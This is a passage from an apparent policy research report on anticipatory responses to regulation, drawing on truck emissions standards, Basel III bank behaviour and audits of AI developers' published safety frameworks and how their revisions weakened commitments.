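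Early buying also seems to depend on the rule. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins saw no similarly strong surge around the standards of 1998, 2002 or 2010. They suggest that the 2007 standards were the most expensive and required technology that truckers did not trust. But Lam and Bausell (2007), in *Strategic Behaviors Toward Environmental Regulation*, found that truck production in the United States and Canada rose by 20% to 23% in the six months before the 2002 deadline. Some early buying is likely, at least in 2006, but the amount is uncertain.

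The best evidence of early buying comes from Sweden. In December 2017 the government announced that owners of new cars with high emissions would pay a higher annual tax for the car's first three years, while buyers of cleaner cars would receive a payment. The change applied to cars registered from July 2018. *Anticipation Effects in Vehicle Markets* (Chen, Tebbe and Weber, 2026) uses the national register, which covers every passenger car.

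| | Individuals | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| New registrations in the seven months before the date | +22% | +25% |
| New registrations in the seven months after | −19% | −24% |
| Average CO2 emissions of the cars registered early | +2.0% | +3.2% |

The surge was entirely in petrol and diesel cars. Buyers of electric cars waited for the payment instead. Dealers helped customers avoid the tax by registering unsold cars before July, because the tax depended on when a car was first registered, not when it was sold. Richer people and companies with higher revenue were more likely to buy early, while people who could charge a car at work were less likely to.

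The reform covered the whole country, so Chen and colleagues had no unaffected group for comparison. But registrations peaked just before July and then stayed low for about half a year, a pattern that few other causes would produce. They estimate the environmental cost of the early buying at about $28 million, roughly a fifth of the policy's 2019 budget. They note that an earlier French reform, announced with less notice, led to a shorter burst of early buying.

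Several governments plan to ban the sale of new petrol and diesel cars in the 2030s. Chen and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that a ban can cause the same kind of rush, but nobody can measure the effect yet.

### Clearing land and emptying the sea

In the United States, landowners may not damage the habitat of an endangered species on their land. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines, so an owner who lets pines grow old risks attracting the bird and losing the right to cut the trees. *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) studied more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina between 1984 and 1990. Owners of plots closer to known woodpeckers were more likely to cut their trees, and they cut them at a younger age.

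The law had existed for years, but it would restrict an owner only when a bird arrived. Owners farther from woodpeckers faced less risk of this and serve as the comparison group. Land near woodpeckers may differ in other ways, such as having more mature pine, but that alone would not explain why owners there cut younger trees. The law gave owners a reason to destroy the habitat it was meant to protect. From 1995 the government offered "safe harbor" agreements, which promised owners who improved their habitat no extra restrictions if more birds moved in.

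In 2015, the Pacific island nation of Kiribati closed a large protected area to fishing fleets. *The Blue Paradox* (McDermott et al., 2019) used satellite tracking to compare fishing there with fishing in waters that stayed open. Fishing in the protected area more than doubled after news of the closure spread but before it took effect.

### Lowering a later cost or escaping it

Companies respond in these opposite ways for the same reason, to reduce what a rule will later cost them. A company acts early in the way the public wants when this spreads out the work of compliance or makes the rule less likely. It rushes to do the opposite when acting before the rule takes effect lets it avoid the cost altogether.

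Suppose a company plans to replace a $100,000 truck next year, and the new standard will add $7,000 to the price. Buying early ties up money, which at 8% a year costs about $670 a month, so the company saves money by buying up to ten months ahead. If the standard adds only $3,230, buying early saves money only if the company does it less than five months ahead. This is why purchases bunch up just before the date, and a more expensive rule should produce a larger and longer rush.

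The rush to buy trucks in 2006 depended on an exemption, because a truck bought that year never had to meet the 2007 standard. If the standard had applied to every truck on the road, buying early would have been pointless, and owners might have looked for cleaner engines instead. Regulators have a good reason to exempt existing equipment, since rebuilding an old machine often costs more than designing a new one to meet the standard. But the exemption also encourages owners to keep old machines running longer. The extra time the AI Act gives to models already on the market is a weaker version of this exemption, because it postpones the duties instead of cancelling them.

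People can also escape a coming rule without an exemption for existing products. The landowners in North Carolina removed the condition that would have brought them under the law, and the fishing fleets took their catch while they still could. In each case, acting early brought a benefit that the later rule could not take away. A factory that releases extra toxic chemicals before a limit applies gets almost no such benefit, because it still has to install the equipment by the same date.

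Who benefits from compliance also matters. Cleaner exhaust benefits the public, but the truck's owner pays for it. Later American standards on greenhouse gases from trucks also raised the purchase price, but the EPA expected owners to recover the difference through fuel savings within several years. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins predicted no rush to buy before those standards took effect, because a company that bought early would give up the savings.

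Early buying does not always harm the environment. When companies add new trucks, freight prices fall and the oldest, dirtiest trucks are no longer worth running. In the model by Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, early buying can raise or lower total pollution. Chen and colleagues found a net cost in Sweden, even after accounting for older cars that left the road.

Governments can reduce the incentive to escape a coming rule without keeping their plans secret. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins recommend phasing in a standard or giving credit for early compliance, so that the cost does not jump on a single day. Sweden could have closed the dealers' loophole by taxing cars according to the date of sale. Shorter notice would also leave less time for a rush, but companies that need to develop new technology would have less time to do so.

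### How anticipation distorts before-and-after comparisons

The simplest measure of a rule's effect, comparing the months just before it applied with the months just after, is wrong if people had already responded. The direction of the error depends on how they responded.

Suppose an invented rule makes trucks more expensive and permanently lowers sales from 14,000 a month to 13,000. In each of the seven months before it applies, buyers make 4,000 extra purchases that they would otherwise have made in the seven months after. A second invented rule requires a group of factories to cut their emissions from 100 tons a month to 60, and the factories have already reached 70 by the time it applies.

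| | Truck sales per month | Factory emissions, tons per month |
|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | 14,000 | 100 |
| Just before the application date | 18,000 | 70 |
| Just after the application date | 9,000 | 60 |
| In the long run | 13,000 | 60 |
| Apparent effect, from just before to just after | −9,000 | −10 |
| True effect, from before the announcement to the long run | −1,000 | −40 |

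The comparison overstates the first rule's effect by a factor of nine, because the surge raises the starting point and the slump lowers the end point. It captures only a quarter of the second rule's effect, because most of the improvement came early and is counted in the baseline.

A comparison group does not solve this. If truck sales in a country without the rule stayed at 14,000 throughout, subtracting their change of zero would still leave an apparent effect of −9,000. Researchers may also see the two countries diverge before the rule applies and conclude that they were never comparable, even though the divergence is part of the effect they want to measure.

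The usual solution is to start the comparison before the announcement and either leave out the months around the application date or estimate them separately, as Chen and colleagues did. If a developer began outside testing in October 2025 because of SB 53, comparing its practice in December and January would show no effect from the law. Starting earlier works for a Swedish tax that the government announced on a known day, but less well when a rule becomes likely gradually, as California's did between the veto of SB 1047 and the signing of SB 53. It also gives other causes, such as a change in the oil price or the release of a much more capable AI model, more time to affect the result.

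## Measured behavior before financial rules took effect

American banks report their finances to regulators every quarter on a standard form, and regulators publish the letters they receive about proposed rules. So researchers can compare what a bank told the government about a coming rule with what the same bank did while the rule was pending. They can't make this comparison with the records on trucks and toxic chemicals.

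### A cap on mortgage servicing rights

Basel III is a set of international banking standards that the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, drew up after the financial crisis of 2007–2009. It requires banks to hold more capital relative to their risky assets. Capital is money from shareholders that can absorb losses. Each country then had to write the standards into its own rules.

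One provision concerned mortgage servicing rights. American banks often sell their mortgages to investors but keep collecting the monthly payments for a fee. The right to those future fees is an asset whose value depends on guesses, such as how many homeowners will repay early. In December 2009 the Committee proposed that banks deduct the whole value of these rights from their core ("Tier 1") capital. During 2010 it softened this to a cap, so that servicing rights could count only up to 10% of core capital. It also raised their "risk weight" from 100% to 250%, so banks would need two and a half times as much capital against the rights below the cap.

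The Mortgage Bankers Association (MBA), a US trade body, calculated how much capital banks would need in a 2012 letter to regulators. Banks already had to deduct 10% of the rights' value and hold 8% capital against the rest, so $100 of servicing rights tied up 10 + 0.9 × 8 = $17.20 of capital. The higher risk weight would raise the 8% to 20% and the total to 10 + 0.9 × 20 = $28, an increase of 63%. Above the cap, every extra dollar of servicing rights would tie up a full dollar of capital.

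US regulators published their version of the rule in June 2012 and the final text in July 2013, and banks had to comply from January 2015. The banks with the most servicing rights had five years between the original proposal and the compliance date.

### How the affected banks responded

*Anticipatory Effects around Proposed Regulation* (Hendricks, Neilson and colleagues, 2023) examined what banks did in those years. The estimates below come from *Responding to Regulatory Uncertainty* (Hendricks, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2016), an earlier draft by the same four researchers.

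Hendricks and colleagues studied 166 American banks that held servicing rights. They calculated the value of those rights at the end of 2009 as a percentage of each bank's core capital under the new definition. Sixteen banks were above 10%, including JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and much smaller companies such as Park Bancorporation of Wisconsin. The other 150 served as the comparison group. The affected banks were larger on average, but the two groups' servicing businesses had followed similar trends before the proposal, and the researchers found no sign that the financial crisis had caused those trends to diverge in 2009.

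Lobbying was measured by searching more than 2,800 comment letters. The affected banks were no more likely than others to write to regulators about Basel III. But they were about 32 percentage points more likely to object to its treatment of servicing rights, with nine of the 16 doing so.

The affected banks also lowered the value of servicing rights on their books. They could do this by changing their assumptions, because the rights rarely had a market price. In 2010 they cut the value they assigned to each dollar of serviced loans by 9.8% more than other banks did. For example, a bank with $10 billion in core capital and $1.5 billion in servicing rights has a ratio of 15%. If it writes the rights down by 9.8%, the rights and its capital each fall by about $0.15 billion, and the ratio drops to 13.7%. This moves the bank about a quarter of the way to the cap without changing the loans it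 services.

A write-down normally reduces profits, but the affected banks' profits did not differ from those of other banks. The affected banks had set aside less money for bad loans, which would have offset the write-downs. Hendricks and colleagues suspect the banks did this deliberately but could not show a causal link between the two.

The affected banks also changed their business by making fewer mortgages for resale, which meant that they acquired fewer new servicing rights.

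| Response | Affected banks compared with others | Change in the business itself |
|---|---|---|
| Objected to the treatment of servicing rights | 32 percentage points more likely | None |
| Lowered the book value of servicing rights | 9.8% lower in 2010 | None |
| Made fewer mortgages for resale | 11.5% fewer in 2010 | Fewer new servicing rights |
| Serviced fewer loans | 0.74% fewer in 2010 | A smaller servicing business |

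All of these gaps except the first, which covers the whole rule-making period, generally widened as the rule moved toward adoption.

In the published study, Hendricks and colleagues found that banks lobbied and adjusted their accounts first and changed their business later, though still before regulators had finished the rule. The 2016 draft had concluded that banks did all three at the same time. Changing the business last makes sense while a rule is uncertain, because a bank that has sold its servicing business cannot easily get it back.

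In the draft, the early changes came from banks with publicly traded shares and from those with more than $10 billion in assets. Privately held and smaller banks waited until the US rule was nearly or completely final. Hendricks and colleagues suggest that listed banks gained more from showing investors that they already met the standard, and that large banks were more certain the rule would apply to them. Both explanations are plausible, but splitting 16 banks into groups leaves only a few in each, so the comparison is not very reliable.

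### Complying with a rule while fighting it

A company that lobbies against a rule may be preparing for it at the same time. In October 2012 the Mortgage Bankers Association asked regulators to scrap the Basel III proposal, warning that its cap on mortgage servicing rights would push servicing toward institutions that "may or may not have the capacity to economically service mortgages". According to National Mortgage News' *MBA Wants Basel III Scrapped, Fearing Its Effect on Mortgage Market*, Bank of America and others were already selling servicing rights to the nonbanks Nationstar and Ocwen, and several of the largest banks had been writing down their remaining rights for well over a year.

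*The Rise of Non-Banks in Servicing Household Debt*, by Hamdi, Jiang and colleagues, found the same shift in the credit records of nearly all American consumers. After Basel III was announced, banks transferred more servicing rights to companies outside the banking rules. The sales were a substantive change for the banks, which gave up the assets, but much of the risk stayed in the mortgage market under new owners. Not every affected bank pulled back from servicing. In November 2012, JPMorgan Chase bought the rights to service $70 billion of mortgages from the insurer MetLife, partly to sell other products to the homeowners.

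The industry also kept objecting to the cap despite early compliance, even after regulators retained it and the higher risk weight in 2013. In March 2026, regulators proposed dropping the cap and keeping the 250% weight, according to *Revamped Basel Proposal Not Attractive Enough for Banks* (Dohnert, 2026). The MBA's president said the proposal included "several priorities long advocated by MBA", according to American Banker's *Basel reproposal's impact on non-bank mortgage lenders*. In June, S&P Global (2026) reported that banks were asking for further relief on mortgages in the final version.

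From the letters alone, an outsider would have expected the banks to resist until the last day, even though balances were already falling. The falling balances alone might have looked like acceptance of the rule.

### Meeting capital ratios years early

Banks were also years ahead of schedule on Basel III's general capital requirements, which were due to take full effect in January 2019. The Basel Committee (2015) reported that all 98 large international banks in its survey met the minimum by June 2014. Their combined shortfall against a higher target, which included a safety margin and a surcharge for the largest banks, had dropped from €485.6 billion in June 2011 to €3.9 billion. Six months later the Committee found that all the large banks met the higher target too.

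Banks met the standard early, but these totals don't show that the coming deadline was the reason. Several banks had nearly failed in the recent crisis, and many would have rebuilt their capital even under the old rules. The largest American banks also had to pass the Federal Reserve's annual stress tests, which check whether a bank would survive a severe recession. A bank that raised capital in 2012 to pass that year's test was meeting a requirement that already applied.

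In *How Do Banks Respond to Capital Regulation?*, Fritsch and Siedlarek (2022) studied 39 regional American banks, with assets between $10 billion and $50 billion, and 675 smaller ones. They left out banks with more than $50 billion. For each bank, they estimated how much the regulation's new definitions would change its capital ratio, then checked whether the banks that stood to lose most had raised their ratios most.

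Regional banks adjusted their capital ratios before the new definitions of capital took effect. A bank whose ratio would fall two percentage points more than another's under those definitions raised its ratio by about one point more between early 2010 and mid-2012, mainly by adding capital to absorb losses. The adjustment was over by the time US regulators published their proposal in June 2012, so the banks had apparently worked out from the international text what the proposal would require. Fritsch and Siedlarek do not claim that the later US proposal caused the change, and banks hit hard by the new definitions may have differed from the others in other ways.

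Small banks showed no such response before or after the June 2012 proposal. Many people in the industry had thought Basel III was meant for large international banks, which explains why small banks did not prepare earlier, but not why they still did not respond once regulators had proposed to cover every bank with more than $500 million in assets.

Fritsch and Siedlarek's results on servicing rights seem to conflict with the earlier ones. They found that banks with many servicing rights strengthened their capital ratios only after June 2012, although the international text had contained very similar provisions since 2010. But Hendricks and colleagues measured the servicing business itself and included the giant banks that Fritsch and Siedlarek excluded. A bank could have begun writing down its servicing rights in 2010 and still have waited for the American text before raising its overall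 capital ratio.

Banks in Britain also waited for a firm text before responding to a policy that would relax capital requirements. Fritsch and Siedlarek cite research by Arnould and colleagues, which found that the banks did not reposition their mortgage lending when the regulator issued a discussion paper, but did after it published its policy statement.

Fritsch and Siedlarek suggest that banks raised capital years before they had to because investors demanded it, wanting to know well in advance that a bank could meet the new standard. They did not test this directly. The early response of listed banks, reported in the 2016 draft, supports the idea, and the crisis had shown how quickly lenders withdraw from a bank they doubt. Investors could also compare banks easily, since every bank calculated its ratio under broadly the same rules.

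Banks also have a reason to manipulate a ratio that everyone watches. In 2011 the European Banking Authority unexpectedly raised capital requirements for large banks. Fritsch and Siedlarek describe work by Gropp and colleagues finding that banks met the increase partly by using their discretion to inflate regulatory capital, without a matching rise in the shareholders' equity on their books. Some large banks also shrink their balance sheets for a few days around a reporting date and then expand them again, a practice bankers call window dressing. This works when a requirement depends on a bank's size on a single day, as the surcharge for the largest banks has. Regulators have proposed using averages over the year instead.

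### Smaller trading books and unchanged risk

The Volcker Rule, part of the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of July 2010, was meant to make banks take fewer risks. It restricted proprietary trading, in which a bank bets its own money on financial markets, and limited investments in hedge funds and private equity. Banks had a long time to adjust. In conference slides from 2015, Chung, Korte and colleagues still did not expect regulators to require full compliance before 2017.

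Keppo and Korte (2018), in *Risk Targeting and Policy Illusions*, compared banks that the Volcker Rule would affect with other American banks. After the rule was announced, the affected banks reduced their trading books, relative to total assets, by 2.34% more than the others. This was consistent with several of the affected banks' public statements that they were complying.

Yet the affected banks did not become safer overall. *Risk Targeting and Policy Illusions* reports that they made the returns on their assets riskier. It also reports some evidence that they took more risk in their remaining trading and hedged less, meaning they bought less protection against losses in their ordinary banking business, such as those from a rise in interest rates. Keppo and Korte infer that each bank had a target level of risk and returned to it by other means.

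A small increase in risk elsewhere can offset a cut in trading risk. Suppose a bank's yearly profit typically swings by 10 because of ordinary banking and by 4 because of trading, and the two are independent. Independent swings partly cancel, so the total is √(10² + 4²), or about 10.8. If the bank shrinks its trading until those swings are 3, the total falls to 10.4. But if it also hedges its loans a little less, and the swings from ordinary banking rise to 10.4, the total returns to 10.8. Shareholders and depositors then face about the same risk as before, even though trading risk has fallen by a quarter.

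*Full compliance?*, Keppo and Korte's VoxEU summary of their study, reports that trading and banking returns at the most affected banks moved together more closely after the rule became law, so the remaining trading did not help to balance the rest of the business. The rule may have had more effect once regulators finished it. American banks held large exposures to share prices in their trading books until then and removed them afterward.

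The truck buyers bought ahead of a standard to avoid its cost, while these banks complied early with the coming rule but still undid much of its purpose. The Volcker Rule restricted a type of activity because regulators could define and observe it more easily than total risk. Firms that prepare early for such a rule will naturally focus on the activity it restricts.

### The cost of waiting for rules

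A study of one rule can't show whether its results are typical. In *Follow the Pipeline*, Chang, Kalmenovitz and Lopez-Lira (2023) traced nearly 41,000 rules that US federal agencies had proposed since 1995 (nearly 43,000 in the 2024 version). Agencies finalized about two-thirds of them, after nearly two years on average, and withdrew the rest after 41 months. On a typical day, about 3,500 proposals were pending.

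Chang and colleagues used software that sorts texts by topic to find out which proposals mattered to which company. They divided the proposals into 100 topics, then ran the software on the conference calls in which companies discuss their results with investors. A company is more exposed when it spends more of its calls on topics with many pending proposals. As a simplified example, suppose 350 pending proposals concern lending and 70 concern financial disclosure. A bank that devotes 60% of its calls to lending and 40% to disclosure has an exposure of 0.6 × 350 + 0.4 × 70 = 238 proposals.

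When a company's exposure rose, its overheads and production costs rose, it invested less in buildings and equipment, and its profits fell. In the 2023 version, Chang and colleagues also found more spending on lobbying and larger cash reserves. These effects were concentrated in small companies and those short of money. In the 2024 version, they found that costs and profits changed more in response to proposals that agencies were likely to finalize, which is consistent with companies preparing for them. Investment fell most when proposals covered matters new to the agency, which looks more like companies waiting for the uncertainty to clear.

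The calculations compare each company with itself over time and allow for industry trends, but they can't rule out other causes. Trouble in a line of business can lower profits, dominate conference calls and prompt new rules at the same time. Chang and colleagues urge caution because agencies seldom impose rules at random.

Even if pending rules caused the extra spending, the study shows how much anticipating them cost companies, but very little about how the companies behaved. Overheads include the wages of safety engineers, but also those of lawyers, lobbyists and people who write policies that go unused. A drop in investment could mean that a company cancelled a dangerous plant or postponed a cleaner one. Chang and colleagues also did not measure the rules' public benefits, which they say must be weighed against the costs.

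Preparing for a rule may also benefit companies later. *Regulation as opportunity* (Cao and Kretschmer, 2026) studied large American lenders and payment companies under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that the EU adopted in 2016 and applied from May 2018. Companies with larger market shares in Europe, and so more reason to comply, had larger increases in revenue and operating income after the GDPR's introduction. In survey data from five years later, they also had more standardized data, invested more in machine learning and had more innovations that raised revenue, but not more that cut costs. Cao and Kretschmer suggest that complying forced old companies to reorganize their data, which later proved useful for AI.

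They describe this compliance as proactive, but they measure a company's exposure to the law, not when it complied. The results therefore cannot show that a bank that finished complying in 2017 did better than one that finished in the last week. Companies with a large European business may also have grown faster for reasons unrelated to privacy. The companies were all in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, whereas in the pipeline study mostly small companies suffered.

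### Banks and AI developers compared

Frontier developers resemble the banks that moved first in some ways. The biggest have little doubt that SB 53 applies to them, and they produce many of the figures outsiders use to judge them. A test is more likely to find that a model could help someone build a weapon if the testers try harder to elicit that ability. A developer could therefore report a lower risk by testing less thoroughly, much as the banks lowered the value of their servicing rights by changing assumptions.

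Banks are supervised much more closely than AI developers. Government examiners work inside the largest American banks all year, while neither SB 53 nor the AI Act stations anyone inside a developer. A bank supervisor can demand the calculations behind a capital ratio and compare them with those of a hundred other banks. There is no equivalent number for the safety of an AI model. The early rise in capital ratios, the most encouraging result in this research, depended on a definition precise enough for banks to work toward before the final rule existed. A developer that must publish and follow its own safety framework doesn't have a target defined that precisely.

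Market pressure may not carry over to AI developers either. People who lend to a bank lose money if it fails, so they want it to hold more capital, and they can withdraw their funds if it doesn't. Investors in an AI developer would suffer from a scandal or a lawsuit, but much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who haven't invested in the company. Investors who want the next model released quickly may even prefer less testing.

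A developer can copy the banks' less creditable responses without any of these conditions, such as a supervisor or a precise ratio. It can object to a draft, revise its assumptions or move a risk to a part of the business that the rule doesn't cover. Those responses are also harder to detect in AI, because researchers found them in banks by comparing standard reports, which AI developers do not have to file.

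## Audits of AI developers' published safety commitments

AI developers mostly decide for themselves what to tell the public. Since 2023 they have published safety frameworks, technical reports on their models, and promises to governments. Researchers have scored these documents against checklists and, more recently, compared successive versions of the same framework. Both methods measure what a developer says it does, and its actual practice may be better or worse.

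### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to search their models for dangerous flaws, with outside help, and to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They also promised to share information about risks with governments and each other, and to report publicly on what their models can do. They said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation covered the same issues.

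*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* audits all 16 signatories. The researchers broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats. They searched what each company had published up to the end of 2024 and gave it a point for each indicator they found enough evidence it had met. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%. The six companies that scored at least 60% all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers.

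The companies scored an average of 17% on protecting model weights, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Those 11 may still have protected their models, since only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything and companies have good reason to keep their security measures secret. Some signatories also do little model development of their own, so they had few weights to protect.

The White House set up no system for checking whether companies kept the commitments they made in July 2023, whereas the European carmakers' promise on carbon dioxide at least came with annual figures. The first full audit appeared two years later and had no measurements from before the commitments for comparison. A company that had searched its models for flaws for years earned the same point as one that started because of the commitments. The researchers recommended that companies publish a report six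 months after making such commitments, partly to show what they had changed.

### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and twelve did. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) name six other signatories that had not, including the French developer Mistral. Mistral also faced duties under the AI Act, but in its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), the Future of Life Institute was still urging it to publish a framework.

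The dates of the first frameworks suggest that a political deadline can prompt companies to publish even without legal force. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) lists every public version and shows that seven of the 12 companies released their first between 3 and 17 February 2025, around the time of the AI summit in Paris. No law required a framework that month. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a framework during 2025.

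Stelling and colleagues at the research organization SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. One criterion is whether a company states how much risk it will accept, such as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. Each framework received between 0% and 100% on each criterion, and firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "we may consider".

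Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. These scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues compared a young industry with ones that have managed serious risks for decades. But a company that copied the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54%, so most of the twelve could have promised far more without inventing anything. The gap was widest in governance, which covers matters such as audits and who can overrule a release. (SaferAI had helped to write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third.)

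For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta. These five may have something to learn from smaller companies. Stelling and colleagues also suggest that companies far from the frontier can promise more because they face less pressure to follow through. For example, a company that does not expect to build a dangerous model can promise to halt one without giving anything up.

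A high audit score doesn't guarantee that a company keeps its commitments. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

### Transparency scores as the laws approached

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose, from their training data to how people use their models. It has now run three times, so it can show whether developers improved as a law came closer. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported in December 2025 that it had fallen to 40. Between the last two editions, the AI Act came into force, its duties for general-purpose models began, and California enacted SB 53.

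The lower scores don't establish that companies became more secretive while lawmakers were demanding more openness, because the criteria also changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators and made several old ones stricter, so a company could disclose exactly as much as before and still lose points. It also scored some secretive companies for the first time, including xAI, which got 14. The earlier rise in scores is also hard to interpret, because in 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit reports, and much of the improvement came from information that companies released for the index.

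The changes at individual companies are more informative, though the new criteria affect them too. Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between two and six points, which the stricter criteria might easily explain. OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped disclosing certain information. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

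Even a real fall in public disclosure would not prove that companies were ignoring the coming laws. The index covers many things that neither law requires companies to publish, and developers were giving information privately to the EU's AI Office. Companies that had signed the Code of Practice scored slightly higher than those that had not, mostly because they said more about how customers may use their models. Signing may have prompted the extra disclosure, or more open companies may have been more willing to sign.

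The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index comes closest to describing companies complying with rules before they bind. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had seven outside experts grade nine companies, and none got an overall grade above C+. The index notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It also says that these frameworks have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

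### What changed between versions

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, looked at how individual promises changed when a developer revised its framework. The collection holds 43 framework files from the twelve developers, including files that a company had replaced without changing the version number. Seven developers had published at least two versions. Zhu traced twelve revisions in detail: four by xAI, two each by Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one each by OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and the South Korean company Naver.

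For each revision, Zhu listed every commitment in the old version and looked for its counterpart in the new one. A change was material if it affected what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firmly the developer was bound, what the developer would disclose, or what followed from a bad result. Replacing "will" with "may" counted, for instance, but moving a sentence to another page did not. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

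| What happened to each commitment | Number |
|---|---|
| Kept without material change | About 230 |
| Strengthened | 76 |
| Weakened, removed or relocated | 230 |
| Added in the new version | 173 |

Developers weakened, removed or relocated 75% of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, which is about 43% of all the existing commitments that Zhu traced. Only eight were relocated, meaning that they survive in another document or as a recommendation. Zhu's count of weakened commitments includes 54 that became stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Without them, the 75% falls to 70%.

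When the 173 additions are included, weakenings make up just under half of all material changes. A framework can lose several old promises and still end up longer and broader, as Meta's did in April 2026, when it gained 57 commitments. But counting gives every commitment equal weight, so a new promise to update a document offsets a lost promise to stop training a dangerous model. It also doesn't show whether a framework as a whole became safer.

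Some of the changes were substantial. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever its safety procedures fell behind its models. In the October 2024 version, it said it would instead "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". OpenAI had said it would continue to give outside researchers and governments access for testing, but its 2025 version let the company decide whether to have outside evaluation. Meta replaced a rule against releasing "high" risk models with one that allows release if safeguards reduce the risk.

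Meta stated its change plainly in its changelog, but most developers were less clear. xAI published no account of any of its revisions. The other eight revisions contained 392 material changes. In their accounts of these revisions, developers did not clearly identify 64% of the changes, omitting 30% entirely and mentioning another 34% only in general terms. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one danger threshold partly as AI progress at twice its 2020–2024 rate. It dropped the number in 2025 and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

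Developers' accounts of their changes failed to clearly identify 70% of weakened commitments and 52% of strengthened ones. The gap nearly vanishes if vague mentions count as disclosure, since the accounts completely omitted 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings. The difference in clarity may reflect concealment, or people who write changelogs may just be more interested in what they have added. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive.

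Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic the highest score, but its two revisions account for 103 of the 230 weakenings. A company with many specific promises has more to weaken than one that promised little. Anthropic is the only developer that publishes marked-up copies showing every edit, though it did not publish one for its largest revision, in February 2026. Separately from the twelve, Zhu traced one revision that had a marked-up copy and found only five material changes among 61 commitments.

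Language models did most of the coding. Claude, Anthropic's model, first coded all 710 commitments and later repeated the process three times. Zhu reviewed hundreds of the decisions individually, but no other person coded the documents independently. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50. Their codes closely matched Zhu's on which commitments had changed and in which direction, but matched much less closely on whether developers had announced the changes. The two models classified 77% and 78% of the changed commitments in the sample as weakened, compared with Zhu's 85%.

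The finding that most changes weakened the commitments therefore seems fairly reliable, at least when Claude models apply these rules. The disclosure figures are less reliable. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the share of changes that developers had not mentioned at all fell from 53% to about 30%, while the combined figure hardly changed.

### Before and after 1 January 2026

SB 53 began to apply on 1 January 2026, so Zhu compared revisions published before that date with later ones. The table also includes the number of new commitments in each period and the results without Anthropic, both calculated from Zhu's figures.

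| | Before 1 January 2026 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions traced | 6 | 6 |
| Changed commitments that were weakened, removed or relocated | 78% | 72% |
| The same, without Anthropic | 76% | 60% |
| New commitments | 52 | 121 |
| Revisions with a developer's account | 3 | 5 |
| Material changes not clearly identified | 60% | 67% |
| The same, without Anthropic | 65% | 67% |

These findings are weak evidence about whether the law influenced developers. The share of weakenings fell by six percentage points, which could suggest that it did, but the fall grows to 16 points when one company is removed. The many new commitments could also suggest an effect, but nearly half of those in the later period came from Meta. Developers explained their changes less clearly just when the law began to require a published justification, which could suggest that it had little effect. However, that comparison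 is between three revisions and five, and removing the same company shrinks the difference from seven points to two.

The two periods also cover different companies, with Meta, Microsoft and Naver only in the later one and OpenAI only in the earlier one, so a difference between the periods may just be a difference between companies. Having hundreds of changes to compare does not solve this problem, because changes within one revision are not independent. The same people wrote them at the same time, often for the same reason.

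The dividing date creates a further problem, which also distorts before-and-after comparisons of truck sales. xAI published a new framework on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 applied. It strengthened three commitments, weakened one and added five. If the law prompted any revision in the collection, it was probably this one, but the comparison counts it as part of the period without the law. The European duties had also applied since August 2025, so the earlier period was not free of regulation.

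### Three explanations for a weaker promise

Developers may weaken a promise because they intend to do less. The clearest example of this risk is xAI, whose draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4, released that July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. In August xAI published a final framework without those thresholds. Whatever the reason, removing them let xAI avoid the consequences that exceeding them was meant to have.

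A weaker promise may also be more realistic. Developers wrote the first frameworks before they had models near the thresholds, and some of those promises were probably impractical. Naver had planned to evaluate its systems every three months, and sooner if their performance rose sixfold. It later switched to criteria based on how people would use a system, which could be a better guide to danger. But developers who learn from experience should find promises that were too weak as well as ones that were too strong. Learning therefore doesn't easily explain why three-quarters of the changes weakened promises, unless the early promises were mostly too ambitious.

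Competition can also make a promise unrealistic. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. This is the free-riding problem from the formal models. Anthropic argued in 2026 that some risks require industry-wide action.
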